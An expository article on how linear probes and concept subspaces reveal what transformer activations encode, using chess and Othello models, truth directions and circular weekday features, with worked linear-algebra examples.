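# From Single Directions to Subspaces: Linear Probes and the Storage of Chess Positions in Transformers

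## Activations, linear probes and transformers that play board games

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out what information they hold. Suppose someone trains a network to predict the next chess move well, using only written records of games and never a picture or table of the board. To test whether the network tracks the position, a researcher can run it on the opening moves of a game, record its activations, and check whether a simple formula can extract facts such as "there is a white knight on f3" from them. Such formulas work well for several board-game networks, but the form in which the networks store the position is still an open question. The usual probe assigns each fact a single direction in the space of activations. A subspace combines several directions and can have an internal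 layout that a list of separate directions leaves out.

### Activations and the residual stream

The networks studied here are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, characters or chess moves, depending on the model) and passes it through a stack of layers to make a prediction, often of the next token. At each layer and token position, the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. The number of entries in the list is the network's width, which is 512 in the best-known small Othello and chess models. An activation in these models is therefore a vector in a 512-dimensional space, with a length and with angles to other vectors.

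The computation starts with an embedding: the network looks up a fixed vector for each token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this vector to a basic definition of the token without any context. A series of blocks then refines it. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at one position on its own. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After layer *l* it is

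h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₗ

where e is the embedding and each o is what one layer added. Every token position has its own stream. In a model that reads chess games character by character, the stream at the end of "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" begins as a vector for the character "3" and its place in the text. Some layers later, attention has carried over information from the earlier moves, and this one vector may hold a description of the whole board.

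Elhage and colleagues point out two properties that make the residual stream a good place to probe. The first is that, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, layers read from the stream by a linear map and write to it by addition. Any later layer can therefore recover a fact that lies along a fixed direction with one dot product, and a linear probe reads the stream in much the same way. The second is that the stream has no preferred axes. If someone rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the 37th of the 512 numbers to mean anything by itself, and it makes more sense to study directions and subspaces. Elhage and colleagues also describe the stream in terms of subspaces. A single attention head often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, and what one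 layer writes into a subspace stays there until another layer deletes it.

### The linear probe

A direction is a vector w in activation space. The score of an activation h along w is the dot product, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , which is large when h extends far along w. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a "furriness" direction, on which inputs about cats score highly. They caution that when a feature is either present or absent, rather than a matter of degree like furriness, the size of the score is better read as strength of evidence than as an amount. This applies to chess, where a knight is either on f3 or not.

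A linear probe for k labels uses k of these vectors. Stack them as the rows of a matrix W, with k rows and as many columns as the activation has numbers, and the probe is

p = softmax(Wh)

Multiplying W by h gives k scores, one per row. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many probes also add a constant to each score, which shifts the score without changing the directions. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations whose correct labels are known and adjusts W until the probe assigns those labels high probability. The network's weights stay fixed.

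Each row of W is thus the direction along which the probe measures evidence for one label. Only the differences between rows affect the probabilities. Adding the same vector v to every row changes every score by v·h, and the factor exp(v·h) cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, subtract a probe's average row from each of its rows before comparing its directions with those of another probe. With two labels, the probabilities depend on W only through the difference w₁ − w₂.

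Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gave the standard reason for using a linear probe even though a small neural network would decode more. A linear probe has little capacity, and the state of a chess board is not a linear function of the text of the moves. If the probe succeeds, the network must therefore have done the nonlinear part of the conversion. A more powerful probe might do some of that work itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the network. Karvonen also fitted the same probe to a network with random, untrained weights as a baseline. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may make its predictions by other means.

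### Subspaces, rank and projection

Two directions u and v generate a subspace, which consists of every combination au + bv, where a and b can be any numbers. The subspace is a plane through the origin, or a line if u and v lie on the same line. A basis is a smallest set of directions that generates the subspace, and the number of directions in it is the subspace's dimension.

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, which is also the dimension of the subspace they span. A probe with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has three labels and three directions but rank 2, because the last row is the sum of the other two and so lies in the same plane. Subtracting the average row from every row of a softmax probe also makes the rows dependent, because they then add up to zero. After this subtraction, 13 rows span at most 12 dimensions.

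Orthogonal projection splits an activation into a part inside a subspace and a part at right angles to it. Choose a basis of unit-length vectors at right angles to each other, write them as the columns of a matrix U, and define

P = UUᵀ

Then Ph is the point in the subspace nearest to h, and (I − P)h is what remains of h, where I is the identity matrix. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P.

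For example, suppose activations have only two entries and the subspace is the line along the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the activation is h = (10, 5).

- The score of h along u is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.
- The projection is 10 times u, so Ph = (6, 8).
- The remainder is (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3).
- The remainder has a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 along u.

A classifier can recover h's score along u from (6, 8) but not from (4, −3), although (4, −3) may still contain related information. In a real network, U might have 512 rows and 5 columns. Uᵀh is then a list of 5 numbers, and a subspace probe predicts the label from those instead of the original 512.

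Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, build their definitions on these projections. They note that earlier work tends to describe binary concepts, such as past versus present tense, as directions, and concepts with many classes, such as parts of speech, as low-dimensional subspaces. They also treat the rows of an ordinary linear probe as one way to generate a concept's subspace. Fitting a probe with many labels therefore picks out a subspace, even if the researcher never examines it as a whole.

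### Models that read moves and models that read the board

Transformers that play board games come in two kinds, and a probe has a different job in each.

The first kind receives a list of moves. OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced, is the standard example. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes OthelloGPT as a model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Its only input is the sequence of move tokens. Cao and colleagues take activations from the residual stream after layer 5, where they found that decoding works well.

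Karvonen applied the design to chess. He trained models of 8 and 16 layers, again of width 512, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Their input was the usual notation for chess games, with one character per token. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses a 12-layer model of width 768 and a notation that gives each move as a starting square and a destination. A knight's move from b1 to c3 becomes two tokens, "b1" and "c3". Neither notation fully describes a move, since "Nf3" usually omits the starting square and "b1c3" omits the piece. To determine which moves are legal next, the model has to infer the missing information from earlier moves.

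A model of the second kind receives the position itself. *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), uses the 64 squares as tokens. Each square enters as a list of 12 numbers, one for each combination of piece type and colour, with a 1 for the piece on the square and only zeros if it is empty. The model normally receives the seven preceding positions as well. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, also has a transformer version with one token per square, which Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. A third design, a 270-million-parameter transformer by Ruoss and colleagues, reads a FEN string, a one-line text description of the position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) analyses activations from that model's 18 layers, each with 79 token positions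 and a width of 1,024.

Decoding a knight's position from a model that has just received it as input would show little. Lin and colleagues broke Leela's computation into simpler components and found one in the first layer that was active on the squares with an opposing knight, with 100% precision and recall in their sample. Probes of these models therefore look for facts that the input does not encode explicitly. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests for absolute pins, where a piece cannot move because it shields its own king. It compares the result with a probe on a plain encoding of the board, to separate what the network has computed from what a linear classifier could extract without it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. Its probes use a 1,024-number average of the residual stream to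 predict whether a given chess concept applies to the position.

The two kinds of model also differ in where they can store the board. A model with one token per square has 64 residual streams, and Monroe and colleagues count it as an advantage that each token can specialise in its own square. A model that reads moves has no token for each square, so a researcher who decodes the full position from one of its activations must recover all 64 squares from a single vector. Move-reading models are therefore better for studying how a network arranges many related facts in one space.

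### The standard chess probe

Games suit this work because the true board is always known. A short program can replay the moves of any number of games and record exactly what is on every square after each move, whereas labels for honesty or sentiment in text depend on human judgement. Davis and colleagues also point out that a known board allows a strict test of an edit to an activation, because the rules of chess determine whether the new output is correct. In ordinary language, researchers could often say only that the output looks plausible. Researchers can also take their list of concepts to look for from the rules. Memorised games are unlikely to explain a model's success. Karvonen sampled 100 games that his model had played, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

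The standard probe for chess has 64 parts, one per square, and each part chooses among 13 labels. Davis and colleagues write the labels as

P, N, B, R, Q, K, p, n, b, r, q, k, Ø

for the white pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, the same six pieces in black, and an empty square. Karvonen's formula for one square is softmax(A·W), with a W of 512 rows and 13 columns. He writes the activation A as a row and puts it first, so the directions are the columns of his matrix; turn the matrix on its side and it is the Wh of the earlier formula. He fitted separate probes for every layer, on 10,000 games that the model had not seen in training, and tested them on another 10,000. He also used one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's, so that a piece could count as "mine" or "yours" instead of white or black.

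Per-square accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. A chess board never holds more than 32 pieces, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right on at least half of the squares. Even a probe that is 99% accurate per square would get all 64 squares right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

The format yields 64 × 13 = 832 directions for one layer. The space has only 512 dimensions, so some of the directions must be linear combinations of others. Subtracting the average row for each square would leave at most 64 × 12 = 768, which is still more than 512. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the combinations among these directions follow a pattern. The training procedure fits the probe for each square separately, so it relates "white knight on f3" no more closely to "white knight on g5" than to "black pawn on a7".

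Lee and colleagues call such a collection a bag of linear directions, and they object that it leaves out how the parts of a structured domain relate to each other. Alternatively, the network may build the directions by combining a smaller set of shared vectors, such as one for "white knight" and one for "f3", using a fixed rule. Probes based on either description can identify every piece on the board equally well, so decoding accuracy alone can't show whether the best unit of description is one direction per label or a subspace with structure inside it.

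## Theory: when one direction is enough and when it is not

For a label with only two values, a subspace probe with a linear reader can do nothing that an ordinary linear probe can't. The reader takes the dot product of an activation's k subspace coordinates, Uᵀh, with a vector v of k weights, and

v·(Uᵀh) = (Uv)·h

The right-hand side is a score along a single direction, Uv. For example, if U picks out the first two of three coordinates and v = (3, 4), the score is 3h₁ + 4h₂, the dot product of h with (3, 4, 0). The same holds for a subspace of 200 dimensions. Projecting first only restricts which direction the probe can use. That may help when training data are scarce, because a probe with fewer weights overfits less.

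The class averages lead to the same limit. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations for "yes" and "no", and let a fraction q of the examples be "yes". The overall mean is μ = qμ₊ + (1 − q)μ₋, so

μ₊ − μ = (1 − q)(μ₊ − μ₋)

μ₋ − μ = −q(μ₊ − μ₋)

For a binary label, the two class means lie on one line through the overall mean, so they differ along only one direction, however wide the network is. LEACE, an erasure method covered in the next section, therefore removes a single dimension for such a label.

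One direction can be enough to control a yes/no judgement as well as to read it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses the difference between class means to find one direction for whether an argument is valid and another for whether a statement is plausible, meaning true in the real world. Adding or subtracting the matching vector at late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reversed nearly all of the model's judgements. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of between 0.53 and 0.64 across the settings tested (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Adding the plausibility vector also changed judgements of validity, so a direction that is enough to control one judgement can also affect another.

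Extra dimensions can still matter when there are more than two labels, when the readout is non-linear, or when the aim is to erase or change a concept rather than to classify.

A linear probe with a binary label uses only one direction, even when it is trained on the full activation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the dominant direction among the differences between their activations in a small language model. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction reached 0.938, adding a second direction gave 0.931, and a linear probe on the full activation reached 0.989. On a mixture of harder material the gap was much larger, with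 0.638 for the dominant direction and 0.841 for the full probe. Since the full probe also uses one direction, the gap shows that the dominant direction was a poor choice, and it doesn't support Vicidomini's interpretation that truth takes up more dimensions in the harder material.

### More than two labels

A centred probe with k labels has at most k − 1 dimensions, which gives the limit of 12 for 13 labels. The same limit applies to the class means, since k points fit in a flat space of k − 1 dimensions. A three-way label for an Othello square (black, white or empty) therefore needs up to two directions.

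The number of labels sets only an upper limit on the rank. Any number of labels can fit in a plane if their activations lie at different points of a circle. If each label has a unit weight vector pointing at its own place on the circle, an activation of length 1 scores 1 for its own label and less for all the others, so the linear probe always picks correctly. However, the margin shrinks as labels are added. With seven evenly spaced labels, the nearest competitor scores cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62, and with 13 it scores about 0.89. A network with room to spare might use the full 12 dimensions for the contents of a chess square, while a crowded one might use fewer and tolerate more noise, so researchers have to measure the actual rank.

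Adding a third label to a truth probe changes its geometry. In a two-label softmax probe, the centred rows for "true" and "false" are exact opposites by construction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports true and false directions from multiclass probes, averaged over 16 language models. These directions were not fully opposed, and the probe that generalised better gave the less opposed pair. The paper concludes that truth and falsehood span a low-dimensional subspace. However, part of the departure from exact opposition follows from having a third label. Three centred directions of equal length that are as far apart as possible meet at 120°, so every pair has a cosine of −0.5. A cosine above −1 is therefore expected with three labels, and is weak evidence that true and false would need two dimensions on their own.

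### Information stored more than once

A network may store the same fact in several places. Suppose it stores a label y = ±1 in two coordinates, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first coordinate is always right, but setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers the label perfectly. Removing one direction is still enough to erase the label here if that direction is (1, 1), because projecting it out removes both copies.

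This remedy fails when the copies don't always occur together. Let topic A use only the first coordinate, giving (y, 0), and let topic B use both, giving (y, y). If the topics are equally common, the difference between the class means is (2, 1). Remove that direction and score what remains along the perpendicular direction (−0.5, 1):

| | y = +1 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Topic B | +0.5 | −0.5 |

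A linear probe trained on both topics together now performs at chance, but a probe trained within either topic can still recover the label perfectly, with the sign reversed from one topic to the other. Erasing the label completely requires removing both dimensions.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a similar pattern in real activations. They estimated a two-dimensional truth subspace from statements on six topics and removed it from the activations. True and false statements about the locations of cities were still linearly separable. However, a direction learned from the remaining activations for statements about cities, including negated ones, failed on other topics. They attribute this to topic-specific features that correlate with truth within their topic. A subspace can therefore capture what a concept has in common across contexts but miss much of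 the information specific to each context.

### Labels that cover several sub-cases

The label "there is a white piece on f3" covers six piece types. Whether one direction can represent such a label depends on where the sub-cases lie relative to the negative examples. If an empty square sits at (0, 0), a knight at (1, 0) and a bishop at (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) with a threshold of 0.5 detects either piece. If the bishop is at (−1, 0) instead, no threshold on any direction works, because the empty square lies halfway between the two pieces. All three points lie on one line, so the probe doesn't need a second direction, but it does need a non-linear function such as the absolute value of the first coordinate.

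Even when a linear probe works, its direction may be a bad one to intervene along. Moving the empty square along (1, 1) produces half a knight and half a bishop, which the network does not normally represent. A subspace that keeps the two coordinates separate lets a researcher add either a knight or a bishop.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, built a method around the idea that broad concepts spread over several regions of activation space. Their model describes an activation in region i as

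h = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise

where μᵢ is the region's centre, the columns of Wᵢ span a local subspace, and z gives the position within it. They fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with a 10-dimensional subspace, to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered films, and its local directions separated genres. Another covered the single token "National" in its different uses. The concept of emotions was spread over a neighbourhood of several regions.

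The axes inside each region are arbitrary. If Q is a rotation, WᵢQ fits the data exactly as well as Wᵢ, so the fit determines only the subspace, and the individual columns have no special meaning. The method did well on tests of localisation and steering, and it beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight localisation tasks. This supports subspaces as a practical unit, but it doesn't establish that every broad concept needs a subspace, because a linear reader may still separate a concept's many regions from everything else.

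### Days of the week on a circle

So far, each multi-dimensional case could be a collection of simpler features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features can't be split up at all. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

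- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- **Mixture:** the feature consists of two groups of cases that never overlap, and in one of them b is constant. Their example is a breed of dog, coded with a separate coordinate for each breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. This is a stricter requirement than having a rank above one. If a network gave each of the 13 possible contents of a chess square its own corner of a 12-dimensional figure, the feature would have rank 12 but would still be reducible, because it would be a mixture of mutually exclusive alternatives.

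Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where zero means independence:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of examples that fit in a thin band around some line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

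The maximum is over all v and c, with ε set to 0.1. A circle does well on both tests. Knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent. A thin band can contain only a small part of the circumference.

To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors into clusters and applied the two tests to the subspace of each cluster. In GPT-2 they found days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They also found the days and months in Mistral 7B.

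They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. For each layer, they reduced the activations at the day or month token to five dimensions, fitted a plane in which the days or months lay on a circle, and moved the activation to the point for a different day or month. They also replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average over all prompts, in case it held copies of the original day or month that would have preserved the original answer. In early layers, this changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points at many angles and distances from the circle's centre, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

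These experiments show that the plane was enough to carry the day or month into the rest of the computation. They don't show that the model added days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

Later work has weakened the case for computation on the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?" The model represents the month on a circle at the token "August". It then adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14, and converts this to February in later layers. At the final token, the two inputs come together in layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. Copying the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8="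 into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying in the other direction produced 14, or sometimes 114, in a majority of cases. The model's intermediate sums do lie on circles, but these have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month cycle.

It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most about 6° for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the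 model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between them. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They infer this partly from the output's low sensitivity to small changes, and how that relates to normal activations needs more study. Weekdays are also a discrete concept to begin with.

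Two dimensions are still needed despite this criticism, because seven separate points on a circle span a plane, and Engels and colleagues did not require continuity in their definition. The newer results undermine the inference from the shape of a subspace to the meaning of every point in it, or to the algorithm that uses it. Chess pieces are also discrete, so the same caution applies to any smooth curve fitted through their activations.

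### Directions that change sign

A direction can work perfectly in one context and give exactly the wrong answers in another. Probes for truth have this problem with negation. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" often fails on statements with "not". Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. Let τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation for a statement on a given topic as

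a = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. They estimated both by least squares, mainly from layer 12 of the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, and found similar planes in several other models, including Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

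Along t_G, true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, separated with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, where the order of true and false statements was almost completely reversed. Two principal components (the directions of greatest variation) accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations, but more than 60% after averaging out everything unrelated to truth. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German, didn't produce a third significant component. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

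The collapse argument still applies. Truth is a yes/no label, and t_G alone reads it well. An ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement also found a direction that separated them about as well. The plane is useful because it explains what goes wrong when the training data contain only one kind. A probe trained on affirmative statements can't distinguish t_G from t_P, because p is always +1 and the formula becomes μ + τ(t_G + t_P). Suppose the probe uses the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the part of its score that depends on truth is

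τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe therefore generalises to negation if t_G is longer than t_P, gives reversed answers if t_G is shorter, and performs at chance if they are the same length.

All three outcomes appear at different depths of one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the depth Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant, t_P weakened, and the probe generalised to negation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a fixed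 property of how it represents truth.

The formula also fits results from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. A negative cosine means that t_P is longer. As the formula predicts, the affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. This is plausible under the formula because the two lengths are properties of the model, but the results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that the choice of layer also matters.

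### Colour in Othello

Board games contain an even simpler case of a sign change. For an occupied square in Othello, let m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t = +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then the product mt, with +1 for black and −1 for white.

| Owner of the disc | To move | m | t | Colour mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
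| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a network stores m along one direction and t along another. The plane spanned by these directions contains enough information to determine the colour, but no linear reader can extract the colour from it. A linear reader computes a score, am + bt + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black rows add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The scores of the two white rows also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative, which is a contradiction. A straight boundary can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for instance by classifying a disc as black only when m + t is greater than 1.

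The class means show how little a linear probe has to work with. Both the black and the white points average to (0, 0), so the single difference between class means is zero. If all four cases are equally common, training a linear probe with the usual softmax loss gives weights of zero, and the probe can only guess. A small non-linear reader has no trouble, because

mt = |m + t| − 1

for all four points. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value.

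This explains a disagreement in the early work on OthelloGPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues had probed it for black, white and empty squares. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear ones failed, so they concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". The best accuracy at any layer was as follows:

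| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello model and found nearly the same contrast. Their linear probes were 75.8% accurate for colour and 99.5% accurate for "mine" and "yours".

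The 75.0% matches the three points out of four only by coincidence, because the probe also has to label empty squares, which make up a little under half of the board when averaged over a full 60-move game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%, so the measured accuracy is close to what we would expect if a linear probe could find almost nothing about colour.

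### Relabelling or enlarging the subspace

The failed colour probe can be repaired in two ways. One is to keep the linear reader and replace the label "black" with "mine". The other is to keep the label "black", include the direction for t in the subspace and use a non-linear reader, because a linear reader would still fail with that direction included.

The two repairs describe the same network differently. With relabelling, one direction represents each disc's owner, and the network never needs to represent the disc's colour. With enlarging, colour is a concept that occupies a two-dimensional subspace and has a curved boundary. The accuracies, 99.6% for relabelling and 98.7% for enlarging, are too close to settle which description is better.

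Other evidence favours relabelling in Othello. A linear probe can't multiply m by t, so its success shows that the network had already computed who owns each disc. The non-linear probe may have multiplied them itself, and t is easy to supply because the players nearly always alternate. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between players with each move. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent.

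Relabelling works only if somebody thinks of the right label. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white seemed the obvious labels to human observers. They add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the label. For example, a neuron whose value is the square of a distance represents squared distance linearly, but not distance. When no good label is known, enlarging the subspace is safer, but it also makes the probe more powerful, so we learn less about the network from the probe's success.

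The truth directions show why a researcher should try relabelling before concluding that a concept needs more dimensions. In the early layers studied by Poulis and colleagues, the stronger coordinate is τp. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth, so τp records whether the statement would be true without the "not". With that label, one direction suffices for both affirmative and negated statements. In later layers t_G dominates and truth becomes the better label. In OthelloGPT, colour does not become the better label in any layer tested, and the linear colour probe of Nanda and colleagues is still at 74.4% in the last of them.

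In chess, labelling pieces by whether they belong to the player to move or the opponent, instead of by colour, can remove a sign change between White's and Black's turns. Each square still has the same number of possible labels, and the relabelling can't show whether their directions share common factors. Factorised probes test for such factors in Othello.

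## How a concept subspace is estimated

Most estimators turn labelled activations into a matrix Y whose columns are directions associated with the concept. The concept subspace is then the span of those columns. The columns are rarely at right angles to each other and some may be redundant, so they can't go directly into the projection P = UUᵀ. Naowarat and colleagues obtain U from a compact singular value decomposition,

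Y = USVᵀ

The columns of U are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values, in descending order. V gives the weights for combining the columns of U, scaled by their singular values, to recover the columns of Y. The number of singular values is the rank of Y. Each singular value measures how far the columns of Y, taken together, extend along the corresponding column of U, so a value close to zero marks a direction in which they barely extend.

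The estimators differ mainly in which matrix they decompose. For any of them, Naowarat and colleagues recommend three separate sets of data: one to estimate the subspace, one to train the classifier that decodes from it, and one to test that classifier. A subspace that fits chance patterns in one sample will then score badly on the others.

### Stacking the rows of a probe

The simplest choice is to train an ordinary softmax probe and set Y = Wᵀ, so that each label contributes one direction. This assumes that the directions that best separate the labels are the ones that represent the concept.

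The rows need centring first. Suppose that activations have three entries and that a probe for one Othello square has learned these rows:

| Label | Row | Row minus the mean row |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | (1, 0, 1) | (2/3, 0, 0) |
| Mine | (0, 1, 1) | (−1/3, 1, 0) |
| Yours | (0, −1, 1) | (−1/3, −1, 0) |

The original rows have rank 3, so they span the whole space and projecting onto them changes nothing. But all three have the same last entry, which has no effect on the softmax. The mean row is (1/3, 0, 1). Once we subtract it from each row, the rows sum to zero and the rank falls to 2. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form a basis of the remaining subspace, and the activation h = (0.5, 2, 3) projects to (0.5, 2, 0).

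Applying the centred rows to the projected activation gives the same probabilities as applying the original rows to h: about 0.18 for empty, 0.81 for mine and 0.01 for yours.

Centring matters even more when a researcher keeps only the largest singular values. Without it, the singular values in this example are 1.85, 1.41 and 0.77, and the largest is for the direction (0.38, 0, 0.92), which lies mostly along the useless third coordinate. Keeping the top two would preserve that direction and discard most of the first coordinate, which distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones. After centring, the singular values are 1.41 for (0, 1, 0), 0.82 for (1, 0, 0) and 0 for the third coordinate.

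The mean row also contains little information about the network. For one training example, the gradient of the usual softmax loss with respect to row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The probabilities pᵢ and the values yᵢ each sum to 1, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never moves the mean row from its random starting point. This applies only to softmax probes. If a separate yes/no classifier is trained for each label, it uses its whole row, so subtracting the mean would change its output.

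The singular values of W also depend on the scale of the activations. A coordinate that varies a hundred times less than another needs weights a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the scores, so it may dominate the decomposition. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before training removes the most obvious part of this problem.

### Training under a rank limit

Instead of extracting a subspace from a finished probe, a researcher can make the probe go through one:

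h → Uᵀh → label

U has a fixed number of columns, d, and training adjusts U and the reader together. This approach goes back to Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Their probe predicted distances instead of labels. For two words in a sentence with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, they trained a matrix B so that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree

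A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The matrix B maps each activation to one coordinate per row, so limiting the number of rows limits the dimension of the subspace. In tests of different limits on ELMo and BERT, two early language models with 768 or 1,024 numbers per word, parsing accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions.

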